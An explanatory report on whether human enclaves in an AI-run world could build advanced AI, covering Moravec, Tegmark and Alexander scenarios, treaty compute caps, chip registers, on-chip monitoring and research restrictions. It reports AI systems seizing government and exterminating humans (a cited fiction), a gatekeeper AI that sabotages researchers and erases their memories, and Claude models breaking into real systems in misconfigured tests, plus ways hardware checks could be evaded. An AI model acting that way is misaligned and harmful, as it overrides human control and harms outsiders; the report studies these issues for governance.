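# Whether human enclaves in an AI-run world could be allowed to develop their own advanced AI

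## What a human enclave is, and which proposals forbid it to build AI

A human enclave is a territory where people who reject rule by artificial intelligence live under their own laws, with a promise that the society around them will leave them alone. The idea comes from speculative writing about the long-run future. It assumes a handover, in which control of the world's main institutions and resources passes from humans to AI systems. In the AI-run world outside the enclave, AI systems may govern alone or with consenting humans.

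An enclave with its own laws might want its own advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work, including building better AI. In this report, "the ban" means a rule that forbids this, and an "arms ban" means a rule against weapons. An enclave could be subject to either without the other.

In the simplest case, the AI-run world forbids the enclave to build AI but keeps the technology for itself. A worldwide moratorium, by contrast, would make everyone give up AI. How much the ban would affect the dissenters depends on what they object to. Those who object to the technology itself would hardly notice it, but those who object only to losing control might want AI very much, for medicine, for defence, or to avoid depending on their neighbours.

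An enclave is also a settlement between two sides, and nothing guarantees that anyone would offer one. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which nobody does. Two systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the same thing as advanced AI) announce that they are the new government. More than a few percent of humans, but fewer than half, accept them. The two groups fight a global war that kills a large portion of humanity, and those who accepted the new government win with the AGI systems' help. The survivors live pleasantly under AGI control until the systems no longer need a human economy and exterminate them. The story is fiction written to illustrate a danger, not evidence of how likely such a war is. But it suggests that dissenters might accept a territory with restrictions because they could lose a war even if they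 were the majority.

Writers who leave room for dissenters or for communities outside the mainstream mostly discuss forbidden technology in passing, but their scenarios differ in useful ways.

### Moravec: stay human or leave Earth

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published an early version in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He expected robots to reach human competence between 2030 and 2040 and to take over all productive work soon after. Taxes on the robot companies would then pay everyone a pension. He saw this as an extension of social security, with the retirement age gradually falling towards birth. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he described it as a plan to "retire the entire human race".

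The handover in this picture is only partial. Machines run the economy, but robots cannot vote, and human voters write both the tax laws and the corporate laws that engineers build into each company's controlling software. Those built-in laws include what Moravec calls "police" clauses, which oblige law-abiding companies to act together against an outlaw company or robot, by withholding services or by force.

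Humans have no such law built in, so a person who converted himself into an extensible robot would have a machine's powers without its constraints. Moravec thought that if voters outlawed conversion, some people would pursue it in secret, with "very ugly confrontations" once others found out. If voters allowed it freely, transformed humans might trample the planet, on purpose or by accident. His compromise lets people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants more must give up legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, subsidized income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, the emigrant gets complete freedom in space and a severance payment large enough for a homestead there. The emigrant can also hedge by leaving one copy behind, psychologically adjusted to prefer staying.

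Moravec (1999) kept the scheme in *Robot*, along with the sentence that sums it up: "those who would eat of the tree of knowledge must be banished". Earth is the reserve for unmodified humans and the open territory lies outside it, which reverses the geography of the usual enclave. But as in the usual enclave, people inside accept limits on how powerful they may become, while beings outside accept none.

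The essay also proposes something closer to a ban on AI in the ordinary sense. Moravec wanted the built-in laws to limit the powers that robot companies may sell to people. He reasoned that if superhuman robots served as guards and detectives, unaided humans could do little serious harm, so the laws should control their access to robotic technology. He wrote only two sentences about this and did not say which powers he meant.

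Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last, either. On his account, the ban protects Earth from its own residents but does little to protect it from those who leave, whom he calls Exes. Exes redesign themselves without limit and compete, and any that falls behind its neighbours is likely to end up as raw material for one of them. Moravec suggested that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defence, but he conceded in his 1999 book that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever", because sooner or later something from the Ex ecology will return and do harm (passage copied to a mailing list by Jim Fehlinger, 2001, in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*).

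### Tegmark: zones, sectors and a gatekeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark supplied the most varied set of cases in a chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes a dozen outcomes that might follow the arrival of human-level AI. He chose them for their range and does not claim that any of them is probable. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) condenses the list for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In two of the twelve, a moratorium covers everyone, either because a human-run surveillance state outlaws certain AI research or because people return to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. Neither involves a handover to AI. The cases relevant to enclaves are those where a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human level, already exists.

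In what Tegmark calls a libertarian utopia, the Earth has machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. The human-only zones come closest to an enclave in the full sense. They exclude machines with general intelligence at or above the human level, and technologically enhanced organisms. A small fraction of humanity has chosen to live there, in conditions much like today's but with little poverty and with cures for most diseases. Many competing superintelligences own most of the machine zones, and they have agreed among themselves on a single principle, protecting private property, including that of humans. The human-only zones exist because groups of people joined together early on and banned the sale of land in their areas to non-humans.

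Tegmark does not say who banned the machines, but the rule almost certainly came from the residents, since the world outside enforces only property rights. Unusually among these cases, nothing in this scenario forbids them to lift the ban and build advanced AI. This is probably because the outsiders have nothing to fear, as Tegmark writes that no other entity can challenge the power of the superintelligences.

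Tegmark doubts that the zones would survive. The balance among the superintelligences might collapse, and machines that need nothing from humans would have little reason to keep respecting human property. They could also get the land legally by persuading people to sell it. They could encourage political campaigns within the human-only zones to legalize land sales, and he remarks that even a convinced opponent of technology might sell some land to save a sick child.

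The benevolent dictator scenario is much stricter. One superintelligence runs the whole world to promote human flourishing, and everyone wears a device that can watch, punish, sedate or kill the wearer. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors for people of different tastes. Some are for knowledge, art or pleasure, many are for the various religions, and in the traditional sector people grow their own food. Each sector has local rules, but universal rules apply in all of them. Tegmark's examples of universal rules are bans on harming other people, "making weapons or trying to create a rival superintelligence".

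Someone who breaks a local rule may choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from that sector. Tegmark mentions no such choice for universal rules, and banishment would mean little anyway, since those rules apply in every sector, even the Libertarian Sector, which has no local rules. So the traditional or pious sectors may look like enclaves from inside, but they lack the promise that the outside power will leave them alone. The AI carries out every punishment in them, including punishments for breaches of local custom.

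In Tegmark's scenario, some people resent the AI's restrictions. Gun enthusiasts abhor the ban on weapons, some scientists dislike the ban on building their own superintelligence, and some people want more children than the AI allows. Others wish that humans had more say in their destiny, but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Tegmark gives the scientists' complaint half a sentence and does not consider whether it is justified.

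In the gatekeeper scenario, humans build a superintelligence whose sole goal is to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as possible. Humans otherwise govern themselves, so they haven't handed over control in the ordinary sense. Tegmark describes how enforcement might escalate. The gatekeeper would use the least intrusive surveillance available to watch for attempts, and begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If some researchers went ahead anyway, it would try to discourage them, then distract them, and if necessary sabotage their work, perhaps by discreetly erasing their memories of their progress.

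Tegmark's gatekeeper intervenes only to prevent a second superintelligence. Conn's summary describes abundant helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence, which suggests that the threshold is a little below human level. The gatekeeper doesn't restrict weapons, and Tegmark notes that it would not try to stop humans from causing great suffering or even going extinct. Supporters could argue that the rule keeps humanity in charge of its own fate. Critics could answer that it permanently ends technological progress, and that humans might stay trapped in the Solar System if settling the cosmos turned out to require superintelligence. An AI-run world could treat an enclave the same way, leaving it alone except to enforce this rule, and the gatekeeper is probably the most useful of Tegmark's cases as a model for an imposed ban.

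### Alexander: a ban on war that leaves technology alone

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagines a wizard who reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Each colony writes a charter and lives by it, however strict or strange. Alexander compares the result to a libertarian utopia that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed. The essay is political philosophy and has no rule about AI, but it works out in more detail than Moravec or Tegmark do what a common power must do if very different communities are to live side by side.

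The wizard first forbids the communities to make war on one another. To enforce this, he joins them in a united government, UniGov, and every community contributes to a military that crushes anyone who invades a neighbour. UniGov also stops harms that cross borders. If some communities emit enough carbon to threaten others and refuse to stop, it uses the same military against them. It also protects communities from unwanted information. Nobody may broadcast into a community that wants to keep certain media out, or import televisions into one that has chosen primitive life.

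The remaining duty, which Alexander considers the most important, concerns people who were born into their community and never chose it. A UniGov representative teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to reach them. Anyone who wants to leave can get free passage at a UniGov embassy, and a community that tries to stop people from leaving faces destruction.

UniGov has to be stronger than any of the communities to enforce the ban on war, though it does not explicitly require them to disarm. The essay does not say who chooses UniGov's leaders. The carbon rule is the obvious basis for restricting AI, because UniGov would have grounds to stop a community's AI project by force if the project could endanger the others. Alexander does not argue that it could.

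He has his own doubts about the scheme. There is no empty archipelago, and people seldom use the exit rights they already have. Americans can move to Canada or another state fairly easily, but almost none do so for political reasons, because property, family, friends and jobs keep them where they are. He concludes that the archipelago is an interesting pure case for comparison but does not look like a practical solution.

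### Who sets the rule, and who can repeal it

| Scenario | Who sets the rule | What it covers | Who enforces it | What exit it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth as a reserve (Moravec) | Human voters | Growth beyond human bounds; dangerous powers that companies might sell to people | Robot companies, under their police clauses | Exile to space, with severance pay |
| Human-only zones (Tegmark) | The residents, by implication | Machines of human level or above; enhanced organisms; land sales to non-humans | Not stated; outside AIs protect property | The mixed zones |
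| Benevolent dictator (Tegmark) | The ruling AI | Harm to others, weapons, a rival superintelligence | The ruling AI | Other sectors, under the same universal rules |
| Gatekeeper (Tegmark) | The humans who build it | A second superintelligence | The gatekeeper AI | None |
| Archipelago (Alexander) | The wizard and UniGov | War, cross-border harm, unwanted media, coercion of people who want to leave | A common military | Free passage to another community, or a ship to found a new one |

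These scenarios should be weighed as thought experiments. Of the three, only Moravec's restriction is a recommendation, and he defends it in a paragraph. The discussion of the gatekeeper runs to about a page, including criticism of the idea, and the dictator's ban is covered in a single clause. None of the three addresses the terms on which a community outside AI rule might safely have advanced AI. There is little sustained writing on that exact question, and most of the relevant evidence comes from other fields.

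The most important distinction in the table is between self-imposed and imposed bans. An enclave can repeal a ban it adopted itself, but not one that outsiders set and enforce. Tegmark's human-only zones have a self-imposed ban, while his dictator's sectors have an imposed one. The two bans may prohibit the same things, and daily life under them could be the same for as long as the enclave wants no advanced AI. The difference matters when the enclave changes its mind, which it might do for a reason as ordinary as a sick child, as in Tegmark's example.

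Moravec's scheme is harder to classify. The limit is self-imposed for the majority who vote for it, but it is forced on an earthling who wants to become something more and faces exile for refusing it. Any enclave that banned AI by majority vote would put its own scientists in that position, along with its children, who had no part in the vote. Exit rights of the kind Alexander describes would help, though his remarks on how few people move suggest that they would not help much.

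A mixed form, which none of these writers discusses, may be the most likely in practice. The founders of an enclave might accept the ban by treaty in exchange for their territory. They would have consented to it, and many might have wanted it anyway. But an AI-run world that relied on the treaty for its safety would not let the founders' grandchildren vote to cancel it, so the ban would be imposed on them.

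## What exactly would be forbidden, and how it could be checked

A treaty that forbade an enclave to "develop its own advanced AI" would have to define that phrase, because it covers at least five activities. These need different equipment, and some would be much harder for outsiders to detect than others.

In hosted use, a resident sends a question to a model that runs on computers outside the enclave and gets an answer. The enclave never has a copy of the model, and the provider can log the exchange, refuse the request or end the service.

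Running a fixed model on local hardware gives the enclave more independence. A trained model is a file of numbers (its parameters, or weights), and some developers publish these files as open weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, and no provider can switch it off.

Someone who holds the weights can also train the model further on new material, which developers call fine-tuning or post-training. This usually takes far less computing than the original training, and it can add skills or remove refusals that the developer trained in.

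The remaining activities are training a new model within a legal limit on computing, and training one without any limit.

The ban has to stop unlimited training. It also has to cover modifying existing models, at least strong ones, because a model just short of the forbidden level may need only a little more training to pass it. Training within a limit can stay legal if the limit is low enough to keep the resulting models harmless.

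Read literally, a ban on developing advanced AI would let an enclave obtain a finished advanced model and run it. But if the neighbours fear what such a system can do, they will hardly care who trained it, so the ban would have to cover running advanced models as well as developing them. Residents could still be allowed to use models hosted by an outside supplier, provided that the supplier refuses to help with forbidden projects. Advanced AI can by definition build better AI, so without that condition a resident might use a hosted model to develop the AI that the ban forbids.

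In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty under which the whole world would stop short of superintelligence. They want the halt to begin before anyone trains an AI that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, or that could automate much of AI research. After that point, they argue, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would make enforcement much harder and require more invasive measures. An enclave beside an AI-run world would, by assumption, exist after that point. The MIRI draft is still a good example of what a ban might contain, but it addresses an easier problem.

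### Limits on computing

The draft relies on compute thresholds, which are legal limits on the number of computing operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The number of operations is easier to calculate in advance, from the number of chips, their speed and the running time.

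Each country in the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report it beforehand to a technical body, open the code and data to review, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to give written approval. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues expected many of them to have open weights. They concluded that governments could not feasibly stop people from running these models but could stop large modifications.

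These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the main limit. Scher and colleagues set that limit low to allow a margin for improvements in training methods.

The draft also forbids keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

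A community that stayed under the chip limit would take years to break the main training limit. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of sixteen performs about 2 × 10^23 a year. It would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster arithmetic at lower precision, which gives 7.3 days and two years.

If the same cluster were used to modify a model, however, it would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about six months, or in 73 days on the faster assumption. An enclave could therefore break that limit with unmonitored hardware.

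*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposes much looser caps. The cap on all the computing that goes into a model's output would start at 10^27 FLOP, more than any system had used when he wrote. He would also cap a model's running speed at 10^20 FLOP a second. Developers and hosts would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP a second. He estimates that the reporting speed corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, so the speed cap would correspond to about 100,000.

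Aguirre's total is a thousand times the MIRI limit because he wants it to prevent superintelligence. He concedes that unless a compute cap is quite low, it probably wouldn't prevent human-level AI that could disrupt society. To address that risk, he adds licensing, as well as strict legal liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Outsiders who wanted to keep an enclave from having advanced AI would need either a far lower cap than his or something like his licensing rules.

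Aguirre's method of counting computation may be more useful for an enclave treaty than his numbers. In the *Appendixes* to his essay, a fine-tuned model's total includes the operations used in its original training as well as the added ones. The total for a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger model, also includes the larger model's training. An enclave therefore could not adapt a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and declare only the adaptation. The MIRI draft deals with the same loophole through its post-training limit. Aguirre's speed cap also applies directly to running models, though few enclaves would ever own 100,000 H100s.

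### Why the limits would have to fall

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the efficiency gain at a factor of roughly 2 to 6 per year, citing a 2024 study, and the MIRI draft assumes a factor of 3. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 per year.

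The range is wide partly because there is little evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute and measures how fast capability rose. The results run from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

Even at the lower estimates of efficiency growth, a fixed cap would allow more capable models over time. Suppose a treaty sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency triples every year. After five years, each operation does the work of 3^5, or 243, original ones, so the cap allows a model that would originally have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the factor is 6^5, or 7,776, and the cap allows a model that would originally have taken about 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nearly eight times Aguirre's total cap, even though the treaty's cap is a thousand times lower than his.

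To hold capability steady, the outsiders would have to divide the cap by the same factors, lowering it to about 4 × 10^21 or 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, a single H100 would perform that many operations in about four months or four days, respectively.

The chip limit would have to fall too. If efficiency triples every year, the equivalent of 16 H100s drops below one chip during the third year, and from then on the outsiders have to track individual machines. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. *The Closing Window* similarly concludes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

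Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A cap lowered on a fixed schedule would not account for such a jump.

These calculations assume that the enclave learns the new methods. It might discover few of them itself, but it would still benefit if the AI-run world continued its own research and the results got out. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by restricting the research everywhere. An AI-run world that restricted only its enclaves would have to keep its findings secret or repeatedly lower the cap.

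The enclave could still fall behind outside developers even as its permitted models improved. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued for five years, outside developers would be using about 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, and they would also have better methods than the enclave. A fixed cap would therefore limit the enclave's capabilities relative to outsiders for longer than it limited what the enclave could do in absolute terms.

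### Copying a model instead of building one

An enclave might not need to train its own AI if it can use open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025.

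The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests may understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to Epoch's general figure, the true lag is closer to eight months than four.

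Even eight months is much less time than an enclave would need to build a comparable model under a cap. If developers kept publishing models as they do now, a community that trained nothing could have models about as good as the best outside ones within a year of their appearance.

The hardware limits would not necessarily prevent an enclave from running a very large model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored is sixteen H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.3 terabytes in total. That is enough to hold and run such a model, though the cluster could not serve many people at once.

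Epoch's figures depend on what developers choose to publish, and an AI-run world might publish nothing. The enclave would then have to steal the weights or get them from a sympathizer. Aguirre thinks regulators should expect even closed models to spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure. The AI-run world would have to do most of the work of preventing this, by guarding its own computers and not publishing its strongest models. These measures would intrude on the enclave less than any inspection.

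But once a copy had crossed the border, the outsiders would be looking for a file, or for a few servers whose activity might resemble ordinary computing. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they did not think existing models could clearly speed up the creation of superintelligence, which made monitoring easier. That reassurance would not apply to a stolen copy of an advanced model.

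### Registers, inspectors and power meters

Nearly all hardware checks work better on large clusters than on small ones. The table gives estimates by Scher and colleagues for clusters of different sizes, including how soon after the agreement began they would want each size registered.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | On the register by | How hard to find |
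|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | No attempt |

Chip registration could begin at the enclave's border. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines this requires. An enclave could hardly build this industry in secret, so almost all its AI chips would come from outside, and sellers could record them. Under the MIRI draft, each government would list the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where they exist. It would update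 the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until officials certified their destruction.

A register misses smuggled chips, which can be numerous. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The register also misses clusters just under the limit. If methods improved, several of these clusters might train one model together over slow connections, so the draft restricts research on decentralized training.

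Most residents would never notice a register that starts at 16 H100s. A university or a hospital might, because the draft could require the owner of a small cluster to move it into a larger monitored data centre and use it remotely. If the enclave had no such centre, the cluster might end up outside the enclave.

On-site inspection would find what was missing from the register, provided that the inspectors knew where to look. Anyone inside a data centre can recognise it by the racks of servers and the cooling equipment. Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Both the inspected country and the one that asked for the visit would have to approve the inspectors, and a country would face at most 20 such visits a year. Declared facilities would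 also be monitored continuously, in some cases by resident inspectors, a practice partly based on nuclear safeguards.

Small clusters are the weak point here too. Sixteen H100s make up two ordinary eight-chip servers, which would fit in a cupboard. To rule out clusters that small, inspectors would need the right to enter any home or workshop. Twenty visits a year might matter little in a country the size of China, but they would be noticeable in a territory with a few towns. People who had moved there to escape rule by machines would also care whether the inspectors were human, and a right to approve the inspectors would give them some say.

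Power monitoring is less intrusive, because outsiders can do much of it by satellite. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that uses so much electricity needs substations and transmission lines and gives off heat, all of which satellites can detect. A disguised data centre might pass for an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, so inspectors would have to visit those too.

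Sixteen H100s, by contrast, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as useful only for the largest clusters. A medium-sized cluster might stand out more in an enclave with little industry, but the outsiders would need meter readings from individual buildings to find a very small one. Those readings would also show when people were at home. More efficient chips would make even this monitoring less reliable, and the draft restricts research into such chips partly because they would make a data centre easier to hide.

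### Chips that report on their owners

Aguirre describes several ways a chip could also monitor its own use. It could prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a station at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is within about 150 kilometres of the station. A chip could block connections to chips that are not on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster. It could stop after a certain number of operations until a remote "governor" renewed its licence. It could also help produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and computing that went into a training run.

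Functions like these come closest to separating permitted from forbidden activities. The MIRI draft includes a cruder method that would suit an enclave quite well, which is to limit the speed of connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running does, so an owner with slow cables can run a model but cannot effectively train a large one. An enclave could keep permitted models on its own machines, and outsiders would not have to read what residents asked the models.

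Aguirre disagrees with Scher and colleagues at MIRI about how soon such hardware could be trusted. Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the features a first version needs, and he points to phones that owners can lock remotely after a theft. The MIRI team expects that chip owners could exploit flaws in current chips or decline to install the update that adds the tracking. It adopts an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. Until then, the team would rely on on-site inspectors or on switching the chips off.

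That caution seems right for an enclave, because its engineers would have physical access to the chips for years. Older chips without the new features would leave another gap, unless the outsiders collected or retrofitted them.

Aguirre calls his scheme minimally invasive because it would place requirements on only a few large companies, and the chips could report how much computing they did without revealing the model or anyone's data. That is a fair point about privacy, at least while the stricter rules apply only to clusters of about 1,000 H100s. But he expects the scheme to cover smaller clusters, and perhaps single chips, as hardware gets faster.

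A different worry about licensing is that a governor who can renew a licence can also withhold it, and the same chips might be running a hospital's diagnostic system. The MIRI draft also lists remote deactivation among its possible tools. Aguirre mentions that chips could require signatures from several governors, and an enclave might reasonably ask to be one of them. That would protect it from being switched off only if its signature carried enough weight in the decision to renew. But if no licence could lapse without the enclave's consent, the outsiders would lose the control they wanted from the scheme.

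### Limits on research

Hardware checks become less useful as training gets cheaper, so the MIRI draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. A technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and banned work, which no one could conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. Dissenters who wanted AI mainly for medicine might therefore lose less than they would expect from a ban.

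To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues think this might be feasible because there are so few researchers to monitor. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. An enclave would have far fewer, and the outsiders could probably know them all by name.

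These methods would probably expose a project that needed many specialists, but they could easily miss a handful of people with a new idea. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they accept that a few researchers with common hardware might develop a different approach to machine intelligence. Such an approach might need much less computing than current methods, and then the compute thresholds would miss it too.

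This check would intrude more on an enclave's daily life than any of the others. In a large country it would affect a small profession, but in an enclave outsiders could decide what a mathematics teacher may teach, question her about her former students, and offer to resettle her neighbours abroad for reporting her. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. An enclave facing the same restrictions could fairly ask for evidence that its own research posed a danger on that scale.

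## The argument that an enclave's AI would endanger everyone else

The main argument for a ban is that an enclave's AI could hurt people outside it. It needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI built in an enclave could do great harm outside it, by design or by accident.
2. Once such a system existed, the AI-run world could not reliably stop the harm.
3. The people outside have not consented to the risk.
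4. Nothing milder than a ban would reduce the risk enough.

If all four hold, outsiders may impose the ban even on an enclave that rejects it. Most people accept the same reasoning when a fire inspector stops someone from storing explosives in a terraced house. The owner may be careful and mean well, but an explosion would also kill the neighbours.

### How a small community could do great harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,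 which are very hard to produce.

Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and they have no reliable way to solve the most serious problems between them. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

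An AI-run world may well have left that condition, since AI systems could watch almost everyone and act together. An enclave that outsiders had promised to leave alone would then be one of the few places where it persisted. Bostrom discusses a similar case, a state that refuses to monitor its citizens because it values personal freedom or privacy. He argues that if a single misuse of some biotechnology could kill billions, that state would be a "delinquent" member of the international community, even if it governed itself admirably in other ways. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

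An enclave's AI could endanger outsiders by inventing a weapon that people could then build. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that superintelligence could lead to a "doomsday device", perhaps a biological one, that is cheap and easy to build once someone has invented it. A resident could memorize the instructions and leave the enclave. The instructions might not have to be very easy to follow if the weapon were destructive enough. Bostrom thinks civilization could probably survive a technology that let five semi-skilled people build one small nuclear bomb in a year. He expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions.

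An enclave could endanger others by accident, even if it meant no harm. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons and were confident that it would lie between 4 and 8. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1942, other scientists on the American bomb project had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the yield calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

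AI developers have already had accidents that affected outsiders, though on a far smaller scale. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The tests were supposed to run in sealed environments, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation, so the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In one incident, harmful code that a model published ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company that had nothing to do with the test.

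The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The two organizations it managed to contact had not detected anything either. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It adds that the newest model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. These are the company's own judgements, but its account of a configuration error is plausible. This explanation is not very reassuring about enclaves, because a small laboratory could make the same error and might not have the staff to review its records.

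The evidence makes serious harm from an enclave's AI plausible, but gives little idea of how likely it is. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and worries about relying too much on governance.

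*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. It argues that governments that understood this would sign a worldwide ban and enforce it, if necessary by military action against a country that pressed ahead. If the supplement is right about the danger, a single enclave's superintelligence project would threaten everyone alive.

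But the claim assumes that nobody knows how to control such a system, which is hard to reconcile with an AI-run world. If superintelligent systems already run that world and its people are alive, perhaps someone has learned to build them safely. An enclave might then learn the method too, although outsiders might hesitate to teach it in case it also helped the enclave build more powerful systems. Or the outsiders may have survived by luck, in which case their own systems are probably a bigger danger than the enclave's. Either way, a resident could still deliberately misuse even a perfectly obedient AI, for example to design a weapon.

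### Whether a stronger neighbour could stop it

An AI-run world would have far more capable AI and vastly more hardware than a small enclave that started late. Bostrom and colleagues think the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, might gain an advantage large enough to determine the whole future. If outsiders held that advantage, they would seem to have little to fear from an enclave.

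This objection is very strong if the fear is conquest, but if the fear is damage, its strength depends on whether defenders can block every attack or only most of them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes as both sides invest more. In its models of invasions and of some cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides at first helps the attacker, who finds gaps in a thin defence. Later it helps the defender, who eventually has enough to cover everything.

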